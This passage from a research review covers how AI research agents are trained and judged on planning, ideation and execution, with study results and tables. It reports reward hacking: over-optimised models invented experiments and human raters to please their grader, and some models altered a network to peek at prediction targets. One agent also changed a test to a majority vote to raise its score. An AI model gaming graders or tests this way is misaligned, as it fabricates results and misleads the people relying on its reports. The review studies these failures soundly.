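The average overall score rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of ten, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. For a later version of the paper, Goel and colleagues compared the trained model with the much larger Grok-4-Thinking, and experts preferred the trained model's plan for 59.6% of goals.

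The experts often disagreed about which model's plan was better for a given goal. They were unanimous on only 33 goals, preferring the trained model's plan for 31 and the initial model's for two. These counts are close to those expected if each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model regardless of the goal, and ties were rare. That would give about 34 unanimous wins (100 × 0.7³) and three unanimous losses (100 × 0.3³). The study is therefore good evidence that experts prefer the trained model's plans on average, but little evidence about which individual plans are better.

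The tool-documentation plan helps explain the losses on clarity and feasibility. The trained model's plan included a separate software container for every tool, a knowledge graph linking the tools, live monitoring and controlled trials of each change. This was "far from cost-efficient for a research context", according to Gemini-2.5-Pro, another of the judges. A graduate student might spend months building the infrastructure before learning whether better documentation helps.

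Goel and colleagues attribute the extra complexity partly to the grader, which couldn't reliably recognise waste. One of the seven guidelines is that a plan should use money and effort efficiently. As training went on, the frozen copy that calculated the reward gave the plans better marks on this guideline, while Claude-4-Sonnet gave them worse ones.

### Transfer between fields

Training in one field also raised scores in others. The table gives the average share of rubric items satisfied according to three judges: GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet.

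| Model | Machine learning goals | Goals from recent preprints | Medical goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 25.6% | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on machine learning | 31.4% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Trained on medicine | 29.8% | 32.1% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5-Thinking, for comparison | 46.5% | 49.7% | 59.0% |

The model trained on medicine even beat the one trained on preprints at the preprint goals, where the preprint-trained model scored 30.6%. Training on machine learning helped much less with medicine. Some of what the models learned clearly applies across fields. This could be a general skill, such as looking for confounders, or it could be a habit of giving more detail and justification, since the same seven guidelines apply in every field.

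Experts rated only the machine learning plans, so the evidence for transfer depends on the model judges. Goel and colleagues checked these judges against the human study using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if each side kept its overall mix of answers but the answers were paired at random. The judges' majority choice matched the experts' majority choice 69.2% of the time, and kappa was 0.297, which implies a chance rate of about 56%. The judges' agreement was therefore only about 30% of the way from chance to perfect. Experts preferred the trained model's plan about 70% of the time, so a judge that always picked that model's plan without reading either one would have agreed with them about as often.

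The judges also differed a lot, with a kappa of 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking, 0.27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and only 0.08 for Claude-4-Sonnet. All three were much stricter than experts about individual rubric items. They almost always failed the items that experts failed, but passed only 22% to 49% of the items that experts passed. The low percentages in the table therefore partly reflect harsh marking. An average over hundreds of goals can still be informative when single verdicts are noisy, but it won't remove a preference that all the judges share.

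### Why imitating reference plans failed

Goel and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, a simpler method because the data already include a reference plan for every goal. The share of rubric items satisfied by the model's plans fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. The reference plans satisfied 24.1%.

The fine-tuning trained the model to predict the text of reference plans, and its error on unseen plans fell from 1.98 to 1.13. Goel and colleagues picked the version with the lowest error. This version copied the style of the reference plans, even starting with the same word, but it began to miss requirements written in the goal.

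Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting every word, but only a few words in a plan express the decisions that make it good. So a model can greatly reduce its average error by learning the phrasing. The examples were also poor because Llama-4-Maverick left out important details and reasons when it summarised the papers.

Wang and colleagues reported in September 2026 that they had tried imitation on three sizes of Qwen3 model, using different reference plans, and that the models' average scores changed by +0.9, +0.6 and −1.0 points. They argue that many plans can be valid for one question, while imitation pushes the model towards a single one. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 fits the same pattern, since it also lowered the model's score. But in both of the Qwen trials, language models had extracted the reference plans from finished papers. Better examples might be plans that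 skilled researchers wrote before their studies, including which alternatives they rejected and why.

### When higher grades stopped meaning better plans

Reinforcement learning failed in a different way when it ran too long. For about the first 120 steps, both the frozen copy and Claude-4-Sonnet scored the plans increasingly highly. After that, the frozen copy's scores kept rising, but Claude-4-Sonnet's did not. This is over-optimisation of the grader, in this case the frozen copy. Because the grader never changes, the model being trained has many chances to find and exploit the grader's consistent mistakes.

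At step 180, the model's tool-documentation plan included results from experiments that had never happened, such as a 41% average gain in documentation accuracy across 50 tools tracked for six months. By step 260, the model had also invented five human raters and a 34% reduction in tool failures. Claude-4-Sonnet passed six items at step 100, two at step 180 and one at step 260. Goel and colleagues suggest that the frozen copy may have wrongly counted the invented numbers as specific detail, which the guidelines reward.

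Goel and colleagues stopped training the main model at step 100, where its validation score from Claude-4-Sonnet was highest. This requires a second grader that is stronger than the one used in training. A company training its best model wouldn't have a stronger grader, and Goel and colleagues say it would need human experts for this step. Claude-4-Sonnet was also the judge that agreed least with experts about which plan was better, so it may not have picked the best step to stop at. The human study confirms that the plans at step 100 were better than those before training, but it didn't include plans from later steps.

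### Keeping the criteria out of the question

A model might also earn rewards by repeating the question. Wang and colleagues had a model judge whether each rubric item could be inferred from the question alone. The share that could ranged from 11.9% to 34.1% across existing datasets and was 31.3% in ResearchPlanGen's machine learning set. In the tool-documentation example, a plan can address one item by promising to be "fully automated", though the guidelines also require it to explain how.

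To keep the question from revealing the grading criteria, PaperGym divides each paper into its goal, background, method and experimental design. The question comes from the first two parts and the reference answer from the last two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then writes possible criteria, some from the question alone and some from both the question and the reference answer, and keeps the ten most important. In the resulting set of 20,000 papers from computer science, physics and economics, only 3.7% of criteria can be inferred from the question. The same model wrote the criteria and estimated this share, so another judge might give a somewhat different figure.

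Removing these criteria means the rubric gives less credit for respecting the constraints in the question, which a good plan should do. A criterion that can't be inferred from the question may also reflect a choice that only the original researchers would have made. The most useful criteria are those the question doesn't state but a careful researcher could work out. In the long-document study, "hold distracting text constant" would be a good example. The leakage figure doesn't measure how many of PaperGym's criteria are like this.

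Wang and colleagues then train in two stages. The first is self-distillation, in which one model is both student and teacher. The student writes a plan from the question alone. The teacher, which is also given the rubric, estimates how likely each possible next word is at each point in the student's plan. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This stage therefore gives guidance at every word, rather than one reward for the entire plan as in GRPO.

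The second stage is GRPO, with 70% of the reward from the paper's own criteria and 30% from general ones. In a longer trial with the smallest model, self-distillation alone peaked after about 200 steps and then got worse, and running GRPO before self-distillation gave lower scores than running it after.

| Model | Average over five benchmarks | PaperGym-Innov | PaperGym-Design |
|---|---|---|---|
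| Qwen3-1.7B, before → after | 22.2 → 27.8 | 10.8 → 17.4 | 8.6 → 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, before → after | 29.7 → 34.8 | 16.1 → 22.8 | 13.9 → 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, before → after | 33.7 → 38.6 | 18.7 → 24.5 | 17.0 → 21.9 |
| GPT-5.1, no PaperGym training | 54.5 | 36.6 | 34.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5, no PaperGym training | 52.4 | 36.2 | 39.6 |

PaperGym-Innov tests whether a model can propose a method, and PaperGym-Design tests whether it can design experiments for a given method. Both use papers released in 2026. The gains from training are consistent across model sizes, but even the best general-purpose models score below 40 out of 100 on both tests. Their plans could be weak, or they could be sound but differ from what the original researchers did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded all the answers, so the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

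### Rewards for revising a draft

Two other projects from early 2026 train models to improve a proposal over several drafts. *DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a task called next idea prediction. The model is given a digest of the papers that a real paper cites, and writes a research idea. Another model comments on the draft, and the trained model revises it. A separate model, which is given the real paper's idea, then scores the old and new drafts, and the difference between the two scores is the reward.

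Fan and colleagues separate the commenter from the scorer so that the model can't earn rewards by echoing the comments. They say this blocks common ways of gaming the reward, but they also found that length affected the scores, so they had to penalise ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000. If the scorer is consistent, the score differences between successive drafts add up to the last draft's score minus the first's, so a model can also increase its reward by starting with a worse draft. The trained model's ideas won 81% to 94% of comparisons with untrained baselines, but an idea need not include a workable plan.

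*EvoIdeator* (2026) uses the same nine criteria for every proposal. When a proposal fails one, the judge identifies the passage at fault and suggests a correction, which the model uses in its next draft. The five main criteria include feasibility, a plan for handling risks, and a method that can test the claim. The reward counts all nine criteria until a proposal meets at least four of the main five, and then counts only the main ones. As printed, this formula can lower the reward when a proposal improves. A proposal that meets three main criteria and all four secondary ones scores 7, but it would score only 4 if it also met a fourth main criterion.

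A different judge then graded proposals for 96 test questions. For some criteria, written feedback made more difference than training. Without training, one round of feedback raised the share of proposals with a specific research question from 5% to 91%. After feedback, the trained 4-billion-parameter model met the feasibility criterion in 31% of cases, compared with 25% for the same model without training and 54% for the larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Feasibility was also the trained model's weakest point in Goel and colleagues' human study.

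### Better planning or fuller coverage

The trained models have probably learned some of both. The best evidence for better planning is that experts who hadn't seen the rubrics found the trained model's plans sounder and expected them to lead to better results. Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may mostly draw out abilities the model already had, which is plausible because 100 steps of 64 goals each is little training compared with what a model needs to learn a new field.

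There is also evidence that coverage accounts for part of the gain. On medical goals, Claude-4-Sonnet judged that the trained model's plans satisfied 43.5% of rubric items, compared with 38.8% for the initial model's. But when the same judge compared the two plans directly, it preferred the trained model's only 28.5% of the time. This evidence is weak, because GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained model's plans in most cases and Claude-4-Sonnet is a poor guide to expert opinion.

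Gains also seem to depend on whether the training and test rubrics come from the same source. Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubrics from the same source as ResearchPlanGen's machine learning test, and its score on that test rose by about 11 points. PaperGym's training, which used rubrics from a different source, raised a similar model's score on the test by 3.5 points. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different judges, model versions and training settings. But if the models had learned only general planning skills, the source of the rubrics should matter less.

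To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare three plans for each goal: one from the initial model, one from the trained model, and one from the initial model given a checklist of what graders usually look for. The third plan would be revised until it satisfied as many rubric items as the trained model's plan. People or agents who didn't know the source of the plans would carry them out on the same budget, and the researchers would measure how often each kind led to the right answer.

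If the trained model's plans did better than the checklist plans, the model would have learned something beyond coverage. If the two did equally well and both beat the initial plans, coverage would explain the gain, and a checklist would achieve it with fewer resources. If all three did equally well, training would have improved only the plans' grades.

The experiment would need nearly 400 studies of each kind to detect an increase from 40% to 50% in the share that reach the right answer, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. This would be very expensive with human researchers, but manageable in simulated worlds where the answer is known and an agent can run the experiments cheaply. Researchers should also keep the budget tight, so that a model trained to cover everything would have to choose which experiments to run.

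## Studies that carry out proposed ideas and measure the results

Grading a written plan partly means predicting the results of experiments that nobody has run. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such predictions by paying 43 researchers to carry out ideas from either people or a language model. Experts had scored the written ideas beforehand, and other reviewers scored the finished projects.

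### The same ideas before and after the experiments

The ideas came from an earlier rating study by the same three researchers, in which 49 specialists in language processing wrote ideas and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated others on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea judged the AI ideas significantly more novel than the specialists' ideas. All the ideas concerned prompting (new ways of instructing an existing model), because such projects need little computing power and fit into three months.

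For the execution study, each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether it came from a human or an AI. Nineteen researchers carried out human ideas and 24 carried out AI ideas. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

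| Average score out of ten | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ideas, and scores for AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. Human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. It is significant on most measures only if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, even though each project had four or five reviews. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

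The first scores were also poor predictors of individual projects' later scores. The correlations were mostly weak, and the one for the excitement of AI ideas was negative.

### Why the AI ideas fell further

Si and colleagues argue that people reviewing an idea have to guess what an experiment would show. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a paper's value would depend entirely on the experimental results. Afterwards, almost all reviewers discussed the measured performance, and many noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics or heavy computing requirements. For example, one AI-generated idea for making models more empathetic did not do much better than a basic empathy prompt.

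This explains why scores would change, but not why AI ideas lost so much more, since reviewers examined the human projects just as closely. Overambitious plans account for a little of the difference. Six AI ideas called for people to evaluate the model's output, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. For one of these ideas, a first-round reviewer had praised the plan to use native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

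Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. The researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on each AI idea, but reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for faithfulness to the original idea.

The ban on changing the method made the comparison fairer but less like ordinary research. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, traced eight projects and found that specific results or papers had caused the decisive changes in the projects' ideas. One project aimed to train a model, with only a few hundred examples, to describe tables in words. The first results showed that copying facts from the table was easy to learn but writing fluently was not, so the researchers combined copying with a model that could already write. The execution study tested initial ideas without this kind of re-planning, and nobody knows whether the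 AI or the human ideas would have improved more with revision.

Li and Chen also found a smaller version of this problem with judging ideas from text. They took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and paired each with an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent such mistakes.

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024 and is now about two and a half years old. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with newer models. The gap may be much smaller today, or it may have persisted because newer models also write more convincing proposals.

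### Letting results choose the next idea

An agent that sees experimental results can drop ideas that sounded good but didn't work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the human researchers with a program that turns an idea into code, runs it on a computing cluster and returns a score. The two tasks were to improve a method for training a small model to solve maths problems and to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard.

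In the first round, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas. In later rounds, some new ideas had to combine earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to be unlike anything already tried. The share of ideas that were combinations started at half and grew.

Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the maths problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. It cut training time on the other task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. On that task, GPT-5 did clearly better when it saw earlier results than when it generated the same number of ideas without seeing any.

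Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving over many rounds, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet produced the best maths result in its second round by finding that a simpler training formula worked better and then tuning the formula's settings. The search selected its winner on the same problems used for the reported score, so some of the gain might disappear on new problems.

Si and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model to propose better ideas. The reward was the measured result, or zero if the code failed. On the maths task, the average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.34, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the training-time task, two simple ideas (swapping one standard component for another and averaging several saved versions of the model) made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 after 68 rounds.

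The model had learned to avoid risky ideas. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, so training favoured short reasoning and easy changes. Rewarding the average score encourages this, because a batch in which every idea scores 50% earns more than a batch with 127 failures and one idea that scores 90%, even though the second batch is more valuable for discovery.

Measured results are harder to game than the rubric rewards used to train planners, but they have weaknesses too. Several times during early development, models altered the network in a way that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict. A failed run also gets no credit, even if the idea was good but the coding model couldn't implement it.

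### Foreseeing which idea will work

A model that could predict results would make many of these runs unnecessary. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs of competing methods from published papers. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and allowed to search earlier literature, picked the better-performing method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Models without this training did about as well as random guessing.

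Experts also found the task hard. The majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 of 45 difficult pairs from language processing, while the trained system was right on 29. The sample is small and the specialists spent only about nine minutes on each pair, but the result supports the view that reviewers in the execution study were largely guessing about effectiveness.

Wen and colleagues had access to ideas from that project before its results were published. They paired 33 of the ideas with the baseline each was meant to beat, and the system picked the winner in 21 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it is far too little evidence to let the system decide which projects to fund.

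A much smaller model can also learn the task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that got 77.1% of pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. To get a pair right, a model had to choose the better idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. On newer results from outside language processing, their best version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The main test is easier than real forecasting because its ideas come from the same years as the training ideas, so the model could learn which kinds of method were succeeding at the time.

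The version that did best outside language processing often gave empty reasons, such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions had no dates. Such a model could help an agent rank ideas, but its explanations would be of little use for improving a plan.

Agents also need to judge experiments they have proposed themselves. *rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) gave six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven newly published papers. For each paper, a model working alone or as a team proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance of passing it and ranked the experiments. Separate coding agents then attempted all 415 proposed experiments.

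The forecasts had an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster that used only the overall pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments, forecast about as well, so the extra reading done while designing the experiments did not measurably improve the forecasts. The experiment that agents ranked first was the one model auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing whichever experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Kanke had no human researchers do the same task, so it is unclear how much better a person would choose.

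In half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold, the reviewers, which were also models, still found informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. An agent that treats such a result only as a failure discards evidence it needs for re-planning.

### Seeing experiments before proposing hypotheses

Most of these studies test only one kind of hypothesis, that a method works. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested claims about how two choices interact, for example that one change to a neural network helps less when a certain connection is missing. They used two public tables that already list the measured performance of every design or setting in a large family, so a program could check each claim exactly. In one table, only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims were true.

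A generator could score well by proposing obvious truths, so Yang and Shi also measured how unexpected the true claims were. A panel of other models estimated the probability of every claim, and the researchers corrected these estimates for systematic errors. The score for a set of claims is

R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's corrected probability. A true claim that the panel gave a 30% chance adds 0.7, and a false one with the same chance subtracts 0.3. If a model's claims are true exactly as often as the panel expects, R averages zero.

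In one condition of the pre-registered study, whose tests and criteria were fixed in advance, GPT-6 Astra designed 100 small experiments, read the results and then proposed ten hypotheses. It also received the same experiments with the results shuffled or withheld. In both tables, R was about 1.4 higher with the real results than with shuffled ones, and about 0.9 higher than when they were withheld. The model was therefore using what the experiments showed, not just benefiting from having designed them.

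Better-informed hypotheses were not always more reliable. In the table of training settings, 95% of the model's claims were true after it had seen results, compared with 90% when it proposed claims directly. In the table of network designs, the share of true claims fell from 69% to 50% as the model moved to less expected claims. On the training settings, asking for 40 claims at once raised R about as much and cost a third less. For the Claude models, an early apparent benefit of seeing experiments disappeared after a correction to how Yang and Shi measured surprise, though Opus 5.5 still gained with some choices of panel.

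Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better when it selected among drafts. It wrote 30 claims about network designs, then kept the ten it thought likely to be true but expected other models to doubt. Compared with proposing ten directly, this raised R by 1.77 and the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. Picking ten of the 30 at random gave only a small gain, so most of the improvement came from how the model chose. However, a few recurring claims account for much of the effect, and Yang and Shi confirmed it for only one model and one table.

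They also had another model rewrite the harness's instructions to raise a model judge's scores for novelty and quality. The scores went up, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. The new instructions banned two kinds of claim because experts would find them obvious, and those were the kinds most often true. This was one harness from one optimisation run, but it shows that a system selected for impressing reviewers can learn to avoid claims that are likely to be true, which is one way an ideation–execution gap can arise.

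### A narrower and different range of ideas

Good selection can't help if none of the drafts contains the right idea. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, July 2026) compared 11,683 ideas from published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences with ideas from nine models. For each paper, a model received the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired the paper, and proposed a new idea. Another model then classified the motivation and method of every idea.

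| | Human ideas | AI ideas, range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method mainly combines existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across seven kinds of motivation (1 = perfectly even) | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |

The AI ideas were narrower in range and different in kind. Longer reasoning made this worse in the two models tested, raising the share of connecting motives from 50% to 71% in one and from 52% to 59% in the other. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts didn't help.

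In a closer look at two models, human ideas were more likely than the models' ideas to replace a component (9.1% against 0.9%) or to separate two things that earlier work had mixed together (2.3% against 0.2%). The better plan for the long-document study likewise separates length from distracting text. An agent that habitually combines approaches might instead propose adding a search tool to a model trained on longer documents, which wouldn't reveal the cause.

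The comparison may exaggerate the difference. The instructions asked models to find gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages them to connect those papers, though Chen and colleagues found the same tendency with other wordings. The models also had only one attempt, while the published ideas had probably been revised. None of the nine models was among the strongest of late 2026.

Getting agents to propose varied ideas is easier than getting them to choose good research directions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025 and compared them with papers from 2026. When agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose their own topics in machine learning systems, their ideas scored 17% for diversity, compared with 85% for the human papers. When the agents were assigned topics and could see one another's proposals,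 their diversity score rose to 53%. But the share of human ideas they matched rose only from 1.4% to 2.3%, while human papers matched one another 13.6% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI proposals that match no human paper could be overlooked opportunities. Experts reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which was which, and they rated the unmatched proposals lowest. These proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success, but that comparison favours the papers because researchers had already tried the papers' ideas and found the results worth publishing.

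### Separating the idea, the plan and the execution

A project can fail because its idea was wrong, its plan tested the idea badly, or someone carried out the plan carelessly. In IdeaTaste, the models' proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and motivation than on the concrete approach and research plan. This suggests that models have more trouble turning a direction into a workable study than finding the direction. But a detailed plan is also harder to match than a broad problem, so comparing proposals from two good researchers would show part of the same difference.

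The human execution study separates the effects of execution from those of the proposal fairly well, but it can't separate the idea from the plan because each proposal contained both. The researchers' changes give some clues about the plans. They replaced or added metrics about twice as often per project for AI ideas, while human ideas more often left out the exact wording of prompts. Even with these repairs, the AI ideas compared less well with the human ideas after execution than before, so the ideas themselves were probably part of the problem. To confirm this, Si and colleagues would have needed experts to write new plans for some of the AI ideas before anyone carried them out.

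In automated systems, the choice of coding model can change how an idea is judged. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the maths task, 84% of them ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. An idea's score from one automated run therefore depends partly on the coding model, and having a second model implement the same idea would show how much.

In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the full version of P-Zero Research's work on research taste, a model or human expert chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs all the code. Each of the eight tasks has a fixed goal and allows 40 hours on one graphics processor. Models are compared with the best of the attempts by at least two experts on each task.

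Efficiency here is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it chose experiments more efficiently than the experts. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can plan experiments well when someone else has defined the problem and supplied a reliable measure of success.

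Both models scored lower when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks. Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never tried this harder version. Both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data resembling the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of the task's training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

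None of the 540 final submissions by models contained a major component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so the tasks don't show whether models can have original ideas. Models and people did treat noisy results differently. In the strongest human runs, participants first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had no good way to tell a real improvement from a lucky run.

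## Comparisons of agents with and without planning mechanisms

TasteVal left every choice of experiment to the model. In most research agents, the harness controls when the model proposes ideas, which results it builds on and when it has to move on. Developers have rarely run ablations that isolate planning. The most informative ablation, on a system called Station, removed two mechanisms together.

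### Fixed stages and tree search

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with several universities. The first version has the simplest design and works through set stages in order. People supply working code for one topic. A language model then proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and discards those too close to published work. It runs up to five experiments one after another and records the results in a journal that it uses in later steps.

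*Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2025) separates planning from execution more strictly. Its agents write and approve a complete plan, then a controller assigns the steps. This keeps the work orderly but is poorly suited to studies where a later step shows that an earlier one was a mistake.

AI Scientist-v2 works in four stages: a preliminary investigation, tuning of settings, the main experiments and ablations. Within each stage, it grows a tree in which every node is one experiment, with a short plan, its code and its results. It extends several nodes in parallel, repairing those that failed and building on those that a model rates as promising. At the end of the stage, a model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there. The results therefore affect which branch continues, but not the order of the stages.

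The developers tested AI Scientist-v2 by submitting three of its manuscripts, unedited, to a peer-reviewed workshop at ICLR 2025 with the organisers' consent. They chose the three from a larger set of generated papers and filtered the output by hand at each stage. One received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The result was a milestone for automation, but it provides little evidence about planning, because nobody submitted papers from a version without the tree search.

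Lu and colleagues varied the size of the search tree, and an automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from larger trees. A larger tree uses more computation and also gives the agent more options to choose from, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of planning. The automated reviewer was also lenient. On 2025 submissions, which its model could not have seen in training, it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers is 17%.

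### Checking the work at each stage

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents Sakana's third system, in which a controller manages several agents working in parallel and checks the work at each stage. One agent reads the task and earlier results but cannot run anything. It must write what the developers call a contract, which contains a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and the rubric items the work must satisfy. A second agent then carries out the contract. The system checks separately whether the work meets the contract and whether the resulting program is the best so far, so it can record an idea as properly tested even when the score didn't improve.

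Lange and colleagues ran ablations on the maths-training task that Si and colleagues used, with three runs per setting. Two parallel workers reached the same peak score as one worker in less than half the time, but four did no better than two. When workers couldn't see one another's conclusions, the search slowed, but the difference in final best scores was not statistically significant. No ablation removed the contract. In a separate comparison of 70 runs on five tasks, changing the model mattered more than changing the coding program the controller used.

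The contract also missed a change that one agent made to the test in two of its three runs. The agent scored a majority vote over several attempts instead of a single attempt, which raised the score without improving the training method. No rubric item forbade this, and the researchers found it only by inspecting the programs.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Cloud that starts with a published method, lists its limitations and proposes ideas to overcome them. The system tries each idea on part of the benchmark before running the full test, and uses both successes and failures to propose the next ideas. After most stages, a critic can accept the work, send it back or drop it. The system beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems.

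Its ablations test revision more than initial planning. Gains over the published methods grew as the system revised its ideas, mostly in the early rounds. But each round also added more attempts, and there was no comparison with the same number of fresh ideas proposed without seeing earlier results. Another ablation varied how often the system answered a simulated peer review with new experiments, using 49 problems:

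| Rounds of review and new experiments | Score from the reviewer inside the system | Score from an outside AI reviewer | Papers the outside reviewer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 69.4% |

The first round raised both reviewers' scores. The second raised only the score from the reviewer whose comments the system was using. Similarly, Goel and colleagues' model kept scoring higher with its own grader after its scores from another judge had stopped improving. The reviewers' scores also exclude problems on which the system failed, because it wrote no paper for them.

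Both reviewers scored ScientistTwo far above earlier research agents, but this comparison is weak evidence for its design. The comparison used 2 to 21 publicly released papers from each earlier agent, and the systems had worked on different problems with different models.

### Revising hypotheses as evidence arrives

An agent that works for weeks can lose track of why it believes something. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping two records. One holds the plans, results, failures and claims. The other, called a mental model, holds the current hypotheses, explanations and doubts. The agent periodically rebuilds the mental model from the first record instead of carrying it forward, so a belief should disappear once its evidence is gone.

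In a test, the system investigated how molecules that stick to the surface of copper–zinc alloys, which are important catalysts for making methanol, change which metal collects there. Over about two weeks, it revised its plan six times and its goal twice.

In one revision, the agent changed its hypothesis after two methods gave conflicting results. An approximate model that needs little compute, applied to 171 arrangements of atoms, suggested that most molecules made little difference. More accurate quantum-mechanical calculations showed that 14 of 17 reduced the amount of zinc at the surface. From then on, the agent used the approximate model only to decide which calculations to run first.

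A separate auditing agent also overturned the main claim of a draft, that the molecule formate had opposite effects on two types of copper surface because of the surfaces' shape. The auditor noticed that formate also covered more than twice as much of one surface as of the other. The surfaces therefore differed in both shape and coverage, just as length and distracting text increased together in the poor long-document plan. New calculations at matched coverage showed that formate had the same effect on both surfaces when it was sparse, and that the effect reversed on one of them only at higher coverage.

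These are good examples of re-planning, but they come from a single run, and people intervened 16 times. Nine of these interventions were decisions or approvals at forks in the work, and two steered the goal. The study had no comparison run without the mental model. In a small separate test, the system caught 10 of 16 planted flaws without the mental model and 15 with it. If the 16 checks were independent, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The test also measures fault-finding, not the choice of experiments. Fei and colleagues leave ablations of the individual mechanisms to future work.

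### Station and the streetlight effect

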